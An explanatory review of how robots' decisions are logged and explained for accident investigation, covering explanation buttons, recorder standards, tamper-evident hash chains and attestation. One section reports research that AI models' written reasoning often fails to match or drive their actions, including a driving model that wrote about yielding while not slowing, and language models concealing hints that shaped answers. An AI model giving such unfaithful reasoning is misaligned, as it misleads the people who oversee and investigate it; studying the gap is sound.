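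The log is much longer than the answer to a user's question. In one of Koeman and colleagues' examples, a simulated robot produces seven log entries just to adopt and begin processing the goal of holding some rubble. The answer leaves out nearly all of this. It also omits the success of earlier steps in a plan, because Koeman and colleagues judged that users wouldn't count this as part of the reason. A dictionary written for each application then translates program terms into English, and a careless entry would turn a correct trace into a false sentence.

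If Rose's robot had such a button, it could have explained why it was going to the kitchen. Her family would more likely have asked why it didn't call for help, but the prototype can't answer "why not" questions. Its explanations also stop at perception. If asked why it believed the room was empty, the robot could answer only that it had perceived the room as empty. That answer would be true but wouldn't reveal the damaged sensor.

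Koeman and colleagues didn't test the button formally with users. They showed sample answers to the developers of a program that guides inspection drones around oil rigs, and the developers confirmed that expert operators would find the answers useful. The design's main strength is that an investigator can compare every answer with the events it came from. This is guaranteed only where the program actually chooses by looking up plans.

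### What TRACE's scores measure

In Temel's TRACE design, the robot's record includes its reasons, so it already contains an explanation. The design has four layers. The first lists the objects around the robot, each with the sensor readings that support it. The second draws conclusions from this list, such as "the aisle is blocked", and links each one to its evidence. The third chooses the action, and the fourth compares the intended movement with the actual one.

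Besides the reconstructability score, Temel defines two others:

evidence traceability = factors with a documented link to a sensor reading ÷ all factors in the decision

temporal continuity = 1 − (time without records ÷ length of the period examined)

Over the 500 simulated decisions, the results were 98.6% and 99.0%. Temel calculates all three scores from the log alone, so anything that influenced a decision but never entered the log can't lower them. A reading from one of Rose's damaged sensors would count as fully traced if the link to it was intact. The scores therefore measure how complete the log is by its own standards, not whether the logged reasons are true or whether anyone could use them to find the cause of an accident.

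Temel also compares TRACE with LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for estimating which inputs mattered most to a single model output. Temel scores them at 25% to 35% for evidence traceability, but didn't run either method, so these figures are estimates of what their designs allow. In a more convincing test, researchers would put known faults into a robot, give investigators the logs, and count how many faults they found. Temel acknowledges that the scores don't show whether investigators would find the reconstructions useful, and plans studies with investigators.

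### Explanations that make people too confident

An explanation can be accurate and still leave people trusting a robot more than they should. Winfield and colleagues list this among the problems their working group faced, and cite a study in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. They add that such tools may contribute to automation bias, the tendency to assume that an automated system is right. The study is only indirect evidence about robots because it concerned a model.

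The Bristol experiment may show the same effect. Among visitors who saw the diagram, 89% said they understood what the robot was trying to do, compared with 50% of the others. But these visitors scored an average of only 3.52 out of 6 for describing its behaviour. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because one concerns the robot's aim and the other covers its behaviour more widely, but a visitor can feel well informed and still be wrong about much of what the robot does.

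The content of the information seems to matter. Theodorou and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people who were told about an automated system's failures became better at judging when to rely on it. Theodorou and colleagues also warn that patients who don't know their care robot has malfunctioned may go on using it. "I'm looking for Rose" gives a reason and sounds reassuring, while "I lost contact with the fall sensors yesterday" is about reliability and would have given her neighbour grounds to worry.

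### Does a robot's written reasoning match what it does?

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences of reasoning before each movement. This text resembles a record because the robot produces it at the moment of decision, and an explanation because anybody can read it. However, the written plan may not match the physical outcome of the robot's actions, a mismatch that *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap."

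A less visible risk is that a robot does exactly what it wrote even though the text did not influence its movement. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. They tested driving models by checking five links in each written trace, from the camera image through the description of the scene and the justification to the planned path. Another AI model judged whether the links were consistent, and a trace passed only if all five were. Foutter and colleagues had compared this model's verdicts with those of four people.

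On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 27.7% of the basic model's traces passed the consistency check. Further training that rewarded accurate paths raised this to 43.4%, and training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 61.4%. In one scene, where the researchers had added a falling cyclist, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 produced text about yielding but steered without slowing down. Foutter and colleagues stress that passing isn't proof of faithfulness. A model can compute its path without using the text, and then even a consistent text is a rationalisation.

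Researchers have to change the text to find out whether it affects what the robot does. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. They first compared the model's text with its movements over 1,509 attempts at household tasks. When the text contained an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in the next ten steps in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved by no more than two millimetres in the remaining 76.1%. Some of those intentions may have been for later steps, but that doesn't explain the movements in the opposite direction.

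They then replaced the text in 100 episodes. The arm succeeded in 86% of them with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. Chance could account for all these differences. The replacements altered the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth of cases, so the text somewhat affected the movement, but the effect was unrelated to what the text meant.

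The same model gave a different result in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks where the scene allows several goals and only language determines the right one. When the instruction was wrong, supplying the correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, though the arm still did much worse than normal. The results probably differ because Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the model could get the goal from there. The reasoning text seems to matter most when it contains something the model can't find elsewhere.

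The evidence on driving models is just as mixed. When Karnik and colleagues used a second program to correct Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as the model wrote it, the collision rate on 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one example, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's text referred to the green light for traffic going straight on. With corrected text, the car slowed to a stop. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave the same model contradictory rationales and its planned path didn't change, but they tested only one scene. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between how accurately a model answered questions about causes and how accurately it planned a path.

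Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with different kinds of information left out. Leaving out the written reasoning made little difference to the quality of the plans, while leaving out the car's own state and navigation data made them much worse. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that this compares different models, so it can't show whether a single trained model's path depends on its text. Testing that requires editing the text while keeping the model and scene the same.

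Language models without a robot body have a similar problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models with publicly available weights acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had influenced their answers, depending on the model.

With results this varied, investigators can't assume either that a robot's written reasoning caused its action or that it was irrelevant. TRACE's reconstructability score would accept DeepThinkVLA's text as a rationale, because the score checks only whether one is present. If the log of Rose's robot contained the sentence "she is resting, continue to the kitchen", investigators with a copy of the model could rerun it on the stored images with that sentence changed to "she has fallen". If the robot still headed for the kitchen, they would have good reason to look beyond the stated reason for the cause.

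## What a robot's recorder stores

Investigators can replay a robot's decision, or test the reason it gave, only if a recorder kept the data they need. Engineers have to decide what to record before any accident happens. The best-known proposal for robots is modeled on the aircraft flight data recorder.

### From aircraft to robots

The Royal Air Force used the term "black box" in the late 1940s for navigational instruments, as Winfield and colleagues recount in their draft standard for robot recorders. The term later came to mean any apparatus in a sealed container, and from the mid-1960s mostly the flight data recorder, which larger aircraft had carried since 1958. Early recorders stored mainly the positions of the control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements, including the autopilot's heading, speed and altitude settings.

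Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed a recorder for robots that would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal status. The word "ethical" refers to the duty to fit the recorder, not to its contents. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lists as open research questions which data the recorder must store, how often and over what period, and how to keep the data private.

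Recorders have limited space and overwrite their oldest data, so the period they cover matters. According to Winfield and colleagues, an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. In their story about Rose, her robot's recorder holds 24 hours. The robot's connection failed on and off throughout that time, so the investigators can't tell from the recorder when the failures began.

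The same study lists what a recorder should store for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The list includes compressed samples of pictures and sound, touches on the screen, motor commands, joint positions, and the robot's speech, battery level, internet connection and position in the building. The recorder should also store high-level decisions. For spoken commands, it should ideally keep both the raw sound and the text the speech recogniser produced. With both, an investigator could tell whether the robot misheard a command or heard it correctly and did the wrong thing.

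Winfield began programming a recorder a few years after the proposal. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) gives an example for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. The recorder stores two motor values, eight infrared readings, the battery level and a number for the current decision, such as 1 for "stop" or 2 for "turn left". Winfield suggested that the entry could also include an angle and a reason, as in "turn left, 40 degrees, avoid obstacle right".

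### Three types of record

The draft standard, version 0.1, followed in 2022 as a request for comments. It covers social robots, meaning service robots designed to interact with people. The recorder can be software inside the robot's controller or a separate program connected over a network.

A recorder that follows the draft holds one "meta data" record, which identifies the robot and its manufacturer and names a responsible person, with contact details. It also holds one "data data" record, which gives the number of stored records and the times of the oldest and newest. The other records are "robot data" records of what the robot sensed and did. The recorder writes these in order from 1 to *n*, where *n* depends on the storage space, and then starts again at 1, replacing the oldest.

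The draft contains no instruction to stop overwriting after an accident. If Rose's neighbour left the robot running, it would therefore gradually erase its own log, but if she switched it off, it would lose whatever it held only in working memory. She couldn't be expected to know about either risk.

The draft requires a responsible person, which the IEEE's levels for investigators don't mention. It is weaker on software, because the robot's version number is optional and there is no separate field for the version of its software or its trained model. The recorder also holds only one meta data record, so a version number entered after an update would replace the old one, even though many of the stored records might date from before the update.

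The draft requires a robot data record to include only the record's size, the recorder's date and time, the robot's own time and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the contents to reveal errors. Data on motors, sensors, speech and decisions is optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft without storing any of it.

This flexibility is sensible because a robot without a microphone can't record sound. The same reason doesn't apply to decisions, since Winfield and colleagues describe decision-making as one of the three main subsystems of every intelligent robot. Without the decision field, a recorder would reach no higher than level 2 of the IEEE's scheme for investigators. Even when that field is included, the reason for a decision is optional, and the recorder stores an empty string if the robot doesn't supply one.

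The draft also has no standard fields for the robot's position or its estimate of a person's position. The list for Pepper included the robot's position, and Rose's investigators needed the estimate. A manufacturer can store this data in a field it defines itself, but an outside investigator would then need the manufacturer's help to read it.

### Reading a sample record

Winfield and colleagues include a sample record from a simple wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. The table below gives its main contents.

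| Stored text | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ebbD 2022:04:20 | The recorder's date, 20 April 2022 |
| ebbT 16:40:20:000 | The recorder's time, 20 seconds after 16:40 |
| batL 255 | Battery level |
| actV 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
| actV 002:102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
| irSe 006:0.23 | Reading of infrared sensor 6 |
| irSe 007:0.15 | Reading of infrared sensor 7 |
| irSe 001:0.05 | Reading of infrared sensor 1 (sensors 2 to 5 and 8 read the same) |
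| decC 0020:obstacle detected | Decision number 20, with its reason |
| wifi 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS CFA3569A | Checksum |

Sensors 6 and 7 have higher readings than the others, which fits an obstacle on one side of the robot. According to a comment printed beside the decision, the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. For this decision, the recorder stores only the number 20 and the words "obstacle detected", not the comment, and the draft lets each manufacturer or operator choose what the numbers mean. Without the manufacturer's list of codes, an investigator would know that the robot responded to an obstacle but not that it decided to turn left. The investigator would also need a diagram of where sensors 6 and 7 are on the robot to work out where the obstacle was.

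One pair of wheel angles shows only where the wheels were at that moment. Comparing it with the previous pair doesn't show how far a wheel went if the count restarts after each full turn, because the wheel may have turned several times between records. At half a metre per second, a wheel ten centimetres across turns about three times in two seconds.

The sample also breaks the draft's rules. It omits the robot's own time, which the draft requires so that investigators can compare the two clocks. The signal strength is 255, although the field only allows values up to 99, and the infrared readings should be whole numbers. These are small errors in a first draft, but a program that followed the definitions strictly would reject or misread the record.

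A longer example, meant to illustrate timing, contains a similar error. A "Run" command is stamped 27.1 seconds past the minute, the same time as an earlier "Halt" command, although it comes just after a record stamped 38 seconds past. An investigator could spot the error because the recorder writes its records in order. None of the 17 robot data records in this example contains a decision.

### What happens between two records

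Winfield and colleagues suggest recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds, and a camera image every 10 seconds or less often. Commands from users go into the log as they happen. The distance a robot covers between two motor records is its speed multiplied by the interval:

0.5 metres per second × 2 seconds = 1 metre

In one metre, a care robot could bump into somebody's leg, back away and continue, and the log might contain only two ordinary positions.

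The intervals suit learned policies even less. In the test setup described earlier, each chunk of movement from the policy π0.5 lasts 1.6 seconds, so a whole chunk could begin and end between two motor records. The policy would take about six new observations in 10 seconds, and the recorder would store images from at most one of them. Investigators couldn't replay most of the robot's decisions, because the recorder wouldn't have the images the policy used.

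Storage is the obvious reason to record less often. In the timing example, each image is 307,200 bytes long. The draft stores images as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte and so doubles the size. There are 8,640 ten-second intervals in a day:

307,200 × 2 × 8,640 = 5,308,416,000 bytes, or about 5.3 gigabytes a day

A 32-gigabyte memory card would hold about six days of data. The example probably overestimates the storage needed, since 307,200 is the number of pixels in a 640 by 480 image, and the compressed images that the draft calls for would normally take up less space. Storing images as ordinary binary files would halve the total.

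Motor and sensor records take up much less space than images. A record like the sample is roughly 230 characters long, so recording one every 2 seconds produces about 10 megabytes a day. Recording ten a second would produce about 200 megabytes a day, still less than 4% of the space for the images. Lack of space therefore doesn't justify the 2-second interval for motors. It does constrain images, because saving one of the same size for every 1.6-second chunk would take about 33 gigabytes a day.

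A later recorder built by the same project saved data slightly more often but stored less. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, fitted it to a powered suit that helps its wearer lift loads. Once a second, it recorded 12 values that the suit sent to a laptop over Bluetooth. Half were muscle sensor readings and the resulting decisions to move the elbows, and the other half were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

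After trying the recorder in a staged accident, the team recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered up and working. Without one, a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. But if the heartbeat travelled over the same Bluetooth link, a lost connection would still look like a robot without power.

### Can a robot read its own recorder?

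The draft allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't cause an accident or alter the behaviour it records. The rule also makes the evidence easier to interpret. If a robot could read its own log, the log would become another input to its decisions, and investigators would have to establish what the robot had read and when.

Yet Winfield and colleagues also list as a benefit that a robot could use the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?", citing the "why" button by Koeman and colleagues. They admit in a footnote that the robot's control system would then have to read the recorder, which violates the principle of passivity, and the draft doesn't resolve this conflict.

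A separate program could read a copy of the log and answer on Rose's phone, so that nothing returned to the robot. This wouldn't work if the answer had to come from the robot itself, as most people would expect when they speak to it. Alternatively, the robot could keep a working log for its explanations while the recorder kept another for investigators. The two logs might then differ, so somebody would have to check the robot's answers against the recorder's log.

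A recorder can affect the robot even when data flows only from the robot to the recorder. In Winfield's 2021 design, the recorder would probably request data over the network, and replying would take a little of the robot's computing time. A recorder that runs on the robot's own computer also competes with the control software for the processor. The resulting delay would usually be harmless, but a small delay can change which image a robot's planner uses, as in the timing example by Huang and colleagues.

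A later draft could have dealt with these problems, but none seems to have followed. When Winfield announced the first draft in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), he called it incomplete because it covered only the data and their format, and he promised further versions. The Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, an account of a presentation to British politicians and robotics experts, directs readers to the 2022 text. The exoskeleton paper still cited that text in 2024.

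### Recording the messages between components

To find faults, engineers usually record the messages that a robot's components send each other. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a black box of this kind, designed for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals, where a technician often isn't available. It's meant to be a separate device with its own power supply that records the robot's message traffic without interfering with it. The prototype was a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with a memory card.

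A configuration file lists which data to store from each source and the maximum frequency for storing it. Each source has a filter that can discard insignificant changes and converts the rest to a common format. When a robot finishes a job and returns to its charging station, the system is supposed to copy the data to a central server, where it would also be safe from overwriting. To use the recorder on a different robot, engineers would in principle only have to edit the configuration file and write filters for any new kind of connection.

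Filtering saves space but can make a gap in the log ambiguous. If a filter drops unchanged readings, a working sensor that keeps measuring the same distance leaves the same gap as one that has failed. Mitrevski and colleagues have separate monitoring software that could distinguish the two, for example by checking whether a laser scanner is still sending messages. Timestamps can also be ambiguous, because the recorder uses a message's own time if it has one and otherwise adds the time on its own clock, which may be later than the event.

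Robots that use ROS 2, the message-passing software mentioned earlier, can record data without a special device. ROS 2's *Recording and playing back data* describes its standard recording tool, which stores traffic from topics, services and actions. A topic is a named channel on which a component publishes messages, such as camera images. A service is a request with a reply, and an action is a longer task, such as driving to a room, with progress reports on the way. Engineers can replay the recorded traffic to reproduce a test.

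Such a recording can contain every message on the chosen channels instead of one sample every few seconds, so it is much better evidence of what the robot's components received. It can also be very large, since a single colour camera sending 30 uncompressed 640 by 480 pixel images a second produces about 2.4 terabytes a day. Recording everything is practical for an hour-long test but hardly for a care robot that runs all year.

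*Jazzy Jalisco rosbag2 updates and new features* (2024), a set of conference slides, lists a planned compromise, a function that saves a set number of seconds before and after an event. This would work well for a collision that the robot can sense, but it wouldn't have worked for Rose's fall, because something has to detect the event and her robot never did.

A recording of messages leaves out whatever happens inside a component. For a robot with a learned policy, it would contain the policy's input images and output movements. It would omit a planner's rejected options unless the programmers had made the planner publish them. It also doesn't normally show which message a component used for a particular command, information that an exact replay requires.

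Some gaps depend on the age of the software. ROS 2 could not record actions until April 2025, so an older recording might include a robot's drive to the kitchen but not the request that started it. According to HMAS's tutorial *Recording and replaying data with ROS 2*, engineers who change a custom message format can no longer play back messages recorded in the old format. Anyone who keeps recordings for a future inquiry therefore has to keep the old message definitions with them.

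### Logging a humanoid's whole run

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) lists the ability to analyse a run afterwards among the features that a control system for humanoid robots should have. Calvert would log all the data from a run: sensor recordings, ideally without loss of detail, the robot's posture, the variables in its controller, and the state and settings of its high-level program over time.

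The settings matter because operators of Calvert's system can edit the program while the robot is using it. Suppose an operator moves the point where the hand should grip a door handle, and the robot misses the handle on the next attempt. If the log contained only the final version of the program, a reader could wrongly conclude that the robot had used the new grip point all along.

These robots also move fast. Calvert reports that the humanoid Nadia walked up to a door, opened it and went through in 14 seconds. At the intervals suggested in the draft standard, a recorder would have stored about seven motor records and one or two images of the attempt. Several steps and the hand's movement on the door could happen between records.

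Calvert wants the log to come with software for exploring it, including a timeline slider, a 3D reconstruction of the robot and its surroundings, and graphs of the program's variables. Supervising a humanoid takes so much attention that an operator can't also study its inner workings. But this is a developer's wish list for robots under expert supervision, and it doesn't cover what to keep when storage runs out or how to protect people the cameras record.

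### Logs that record what a step meant

Some researchers store what a robot's measurements mean along with the measurements themselves. The EU-funded project TraceBot did this for sterility testing, in which laboratories check medical products for microbes. People still do most of this work by hand. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, laboratories don't yet trust robots with it, and regulations require a record of each test. The project therefore designed the robot's "skills", the blocks from which an operator assembles a task, so that each would produce a trace.

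*Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of log. The log begins with perception. If the robot looks for a transparent container, which is hard to see, the log records the final result along with each detection method the robot tried, its confidence in the result, and why it switched to another method.

The robot also has a digital twin, a detailed simulation of itself and the laboratory. Before an action, the twin simulates the expected result. Afterwards, the software compares the simulated result with what the cameras show and logs any difference, along with a possible cause. Another program then checks the step against stored knowledge, such as the rule that a container must be open before the robot pours from it. Each check produces a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence and an explanation, and may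 also produce a recovery plan if something went wrong.

The log also stores the camera images, joint positions and force readings on which these descriptions are based. This partly answers the objection that a robot may misinterpret its own log, because an investigator can check a statement such as "container open" against the corresponding image. The draft standard's sample record includes a decision number and a reason, but no link to the supporting sensor readings.

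CORDIS's *Automating pharmaceutical laboratory environments* credits TraceBot with full traceability, with every step logged, reconstructed and verified. The project's report for the period to March 2025 describes only a "first structure" for tracing and first examples of verification. Alt and colleagues overstate what their framework does when they write that it eliminates the black-box problem. The log can show that a detection method had low confidence in a result, but if the method is a neural network, the log doesn't show why. They only hypothesise that such logs would increase people's trust, and they report no test in which investigators used one to find a fault.

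The approach suits a laboratory because the procedure is fixed and engineers can model every bottle and tool in advance. Rose's flat changes from day to day. A twin of it would need to include her furniture, her visitors and anything she left on the floor, and each mistake in the model could put a false discrepancy in the log.

TraceBot also departs from the passive recording that Winfield and colleagues want, since the robot uses the checks on its trace to decide whether to continue or recover. This lets it correct a mistake during the test instead of leaving it for an investigator to find. But if the software wrongly concludes that a container is open, the robot may start to pour, and the log will record that conclusion as the reason.

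## How a log can be trusted

In the story of Rose's fall, the investigators treat the data from her robot's recorder as genuine. A real manufacturer might gain from changing an entry such as "hub offline", and a robot in a private flat is easy to access. In *Black Block Recorder*, White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019) warn that somebody with unsupervised access to a robot could alter its records or cut them short, as could its maker after an accident.

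Anyone who relies on a log needs answers to four separate questions:

- Did anyone alter a record after the robot wrote it?
- Is anything missing?
- Did the stated robot, running the stated software, write the log?
- Were the records true when the robot wrote them?

Cryptography gives good answers about alteration and partial answers about omissions and authorship. It gives none about truth.

### What a checksum can detect

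The draft standard for the ethical black box requires every record to include a checksum, which software can later recalculate. If a failing memory card changes "wifi 1" to "wifi 0", the recalculated checksum will almost certainly differ from the stored one.

Winfield and colleagues specify a 64-bit non-cryptographic hash function but have yet to choose one. A hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length. One hexadecimal character holds 4 bits, so a 64-bit code needs 16 characters, but their draft's field definitions allow only 8, and another table allows only 4.

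A checksum of only 32 bits is enough to detect accidental damage, because random changes would go unnoticed only about once in 4.3 billion cases. It doesn't protect against a person, who can change the record, recalculate the checksum and store the new one. A longer checksum wouldn't help, since it would be just as easy to recalculate. Winfield and colleagues define the black box as a system for "securely" recording data, but none of the fields in their draft holds a signature or a link to the previous record.

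### Building a tamper-evident log

A log is tamper-evident if a later change to it can be detected, though not prevented. Suppose Rose's robot wrote these three records on the morning of her fall:

r₁ = "10:25:00, hub offline"
r₂ = "10:30:00, no person detected"
r₃ = "10:42:07, command go_to kitchen"

Somebody now wants r₁ to read "hub online".

Engineers can start by replacing the checksum with a cryptographic hash, H, which is designed to make it practically impossible to find two different texts with the same code. But if the recorder only stores H(r₁) next to r₁, someone can still replace both. They could also delete r₂ and its hash, and the other two records would look untouched.

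The next step is to link the records, so that each hash also depends on the one before it:

h₁ = H(h₀, r₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

Here h₀ is a random starting number. If somebody deletes r₂, the stored h₃ no longer matches the records before it. Changing r₁ changes h₁, and therefore h₂ and h₃. To hide the change, an editor would have to recalculate every later hash, but a computer can do that in moments.

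The recorder digitally signs each new hash with its private key, a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who copied the file without the key could recalculate the chain but couldn't sign the new hashes. The manufacturer could sign them if it kept a copy of the key. Signatures also don't show that a log ends too early. If somebody removes r₃, the remaining log ends with h₂ and a valid signature.

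Finally, the recorder sends h₃ to an outsider, such as a regulator. The manufacturer can still write and sign a new history, but it can't make that history end in the same h₃. The outsider learns nothing about Rose's home from the hash, but the hash proves that a log existed, even if the manufacturer refuses to hand it over.

The table shows which changes an investigator could detect after each step.

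| What happens to the log | Hash beside each record | Hashes linked in a chain | Chain with signatures | Signed chain, last hash held outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memory fault changes one character | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody deletes r₂ and its hash, and changes nothing else | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody without the key edits r₁ and recalculates the hashes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
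| Somebody with the key rewrites and signs the whole log | No | No | No | Yes |
| Somebody removes r₃, the last record | No | No | No | Yes |
| The robot never recorded an event, or recorded it wrongly | No | No | No | No |

The outside copy protects records only after it arrives. Rose's robot kept losing its connection, so it might not have been able to send hashes during the period that mattered most. Once it reconnected, the next hash would cover everything recorded in the meantime, but by then somebody with the key could already have changed those records.

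### When the recorder overwrites old records

An investigator can still check the surviving records after older ones are overwritten if the recorder keeps one extra hash. Suppose a new record overwrites r₁. Nobody can then recalculate h₁, but an investigator who has its value can check that h₁ and r₂ give h₂, and that h₂ and r₃ give h₃. If the result matches the outsider's copy, both surviving records are unchanged. Without h₁, the investigator could check r₃ but not r₂.

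The contents of r₁ are lost unless somebody saved a copy. An investigator who has a copy and h₀ can test the copy against h₁.

Overwriting also gives people an excuse for missing data. A manufacturer could erase r₁ and blame the storage limit. If Rose's recorder normally holds 24 hours and the oldest record is only 20 hours old, someone should have to explain the missing four hours. The draft standard's count of stored records, with the times of the oldest and newest, would help, but only if an outsider also held a copy of that count and those times.

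### Black Block Recorder and its costs

White and colleagues built all these steps into an extension of ROS 2's standard recording tool. Their system keeps a separate chain for each topic and sends numbered hashes to a blockchain, a ledger that several parties store and check. The blockchain accepts a log's hashes only from the recorder registered for that log, and each hash must have a higher number than the last. The robot and the recorder both sign each submission, so adding a forged hash requires both of their keys.

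White and colleagues give data rates for a TurtleBot3, a small research robot. Its 20 topics carry about 1,000 messages a second, which take 1.4 megabytes a second to record. Sending the hash of every message would use about 400 kilobits a second. Sending one hash per topic per second would use about 110 kilobits a second, roughly 1% of the rate at which the robot records data. Sending fewer hashes makes it harder to pinpoint which message somebody changed, but it doesn't weaken the chain, because each hash depends on all the earlier messages in its topic.

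Each hash and its number take up 36 bytes on the ledger. At 20 hashes a second, one robot would add about 62 megabytes a day, and every party that checks the ledger would have to store all of it. So the ledger keeps only the first hash and the latest ones for each log. White and colleagues write that keeping the first hash protects the entire log back to its first record. This is true only while somebody still has all the records in between, because nobody can recalculate the chain without them.

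In tests on an ordinary Intel processor, the system lost about as many messages as the standard recorder. These tests measured overhead and didn't include any attempt to forge a log.

A care robot could send much less data. The smallest signed package that carries one hash is 965 bytes, so sending one a minute would take about 1.4 megabytes a day. The robot may not need a blockchain either, since a blockchain is useful mainly if the manufacturer, the owner and the regulator can't agree on an outsider they all trust. White and colleagues concede that trust in the ledger can weaken if too few parties check it or one of them dominates.

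### When the robot's own components disagree

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever entries it receives, including false ones. This is a problem if several companies supply a robot's software and each wants to avoid blame. Yoon and Shao's *ADLP* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car in which one component supplies camera images and another recognises traffic signs. The car drives past a stop sign. The camera component's log contains an image with the sign, but the recognition component's log contains a different image without it. An investigator can't tell which entry is false.

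In Yoon and Shao's protocol, the two components exchange signatures:

1. The camera component sends the image with a sequence number and a signed hash of both.
2. The recognition component replies with its own signed hash of what it received.
3. Each component logs its own signature and the other's.

If the recognition component later logs a different image, it can't produce the camera component's signature for that image. If it logs nothing, its signed reply is still in the camera component's log. It also can't avoid replying, because the camera component stops sending images until it gets a reply. The sequence number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature.

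Yoon and Shao prove that a component can't hide, invent or falsify a transfer without detection, provided the component at the other end is honest. If both omit the entry, nobody can tell that the transfer took place. Yoon and Shao warn that components from the same supplier might collude in this way. The protocol would therefore add little to Rose's robot if a single company wrote all its software. The protocol also assumes the log is already secure.

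They tested the protocol on a one-tenth-scale car driving around an indoor track. Average processor use was 77.2% without logging, 83.2% with ordinary logging and 88.7% with the protocol. The log was only 1.1% larger than with ordinary logging. With both kinds of logging, the receiving component stored a hash instead of a second copy of each image. Hashing and signing took about 3 milliseconds even for a 20-byte steering command, and the total delay was roughly twice that because both components did it. The car sent a steering command every 50 milliseconds, so the delay was tolerable, but it might be too long for a robot with faster control loops.

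Neither system proves exactly when something happened. In Yoon and Shao's protocol, each component sets its own timestamps, so an investigator can establish the order of transfers but not their precise times. White and colleagues note the same limit for blockchains. An investigator matching a fall at 10:30 to a robot's log still has to rely on the robot's clock.

### Events that never reach the log

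Rodríguez-Lera, González-Santamarta and colleagues, in *Towards explainability in robotics* (2022), describe how a log can be incomplete before anyone tampers with it. They define two links that an auditor needs. One leads from a robot's behaviour b back to the events that triggered it, and the other leads from an event e back to the facts that software components logged about it:

β(b) = the events that caused behaviour b
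α(e) = the logged facts that caused event e

A link is called perfect if it includes every cause, but in practice some are missing. A robot may stop because a waiting period has run out, with no entry that directly accounts for it. If the robot uses an online service to recognise objects, the service may return an answer with almost no information about how it was produced. A hash chain can't reveal such gaps, because it covers only the entries that exist.

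Logging everything would close some of these gaps, but Rodríguez-Lera and colleagues note that the most detailed logging usually slows a robot down. They therefore distinguish a full mode, used for limited periods, from an adapted mode that records only selected data about the robot's behaviour. Whoever selects the data determines what an investigator can find, and signing the log does not show whether the right data were selected. The study compares storing logs on the robot and in the cloud, and leaves blockchains for later work. Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on that study, have since used a blockchain to protect a recorder for ROS robots.

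### Checking which software wrote the log

A valid signature proves that somebody used a particular key, but not that the robot was running the software its maker claims. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares a signed software log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes about itself, and proposes adding evidence from a security chip.

As the computer starts, it sends the chip a hash of each piece of software it loads. The chip combines these hashes into a few stored values, much as a hash chain does, so that different software produces different values. An outside checker sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs its stored values together with a code calculated from that number and the logged outcome. The checker compares the stored values with reference values for the approved software.

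Sokolov tried four cases:

- With the approved values and a fresh number, the check succeeded.
- With a changed value standing in for a swapped AI model, the signature was valid but the comparison failed.
- When Sokolov reused an old signed statement, the check failed because the random number was out of date.
- When Sokolov substituted a forged outcome, the check rejected it.

All four results were as intended, but the experiment emulated the chip in software, used an artificial log, and involved no real AI model. Sokolov calls it a feasibility demonstration. The work concerns AI agents in general, not robots.

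The method could show which version of a robot's software was running at the time of an accident. If the maker of Rose's robot sent out an update the day after her fall, the signed values from the day of the fall would still identify the old version. This would work only if the maker had set up the chip to measure the AI model as well as the basic software, which Sokolov notes many systems don't do. A robot that keeps learning at home would soon stop matching its reference, unless somebody approved and recorded a new one after each change. People would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the outside checker.

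### Can a certified log show who was responsible?

Du and Chen (2026) go further in *Audita* by trying to calculate responsibility from a protected log. Their system is for groups of robots and AI programs that send each other commands, for example in a warehouse. Each sender signs its message, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. At regular intervals, the system combines the hashes of all recent messages into one hash, and the manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator can each hold a copy.

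After an accident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages, X, whose removal would have prevented the harm. Sometimes it has to hold another set, W, at its recorded values while it tests this. The senders of the messages in X each get the score

ρ = 1 ÷ (size of X + size of W)

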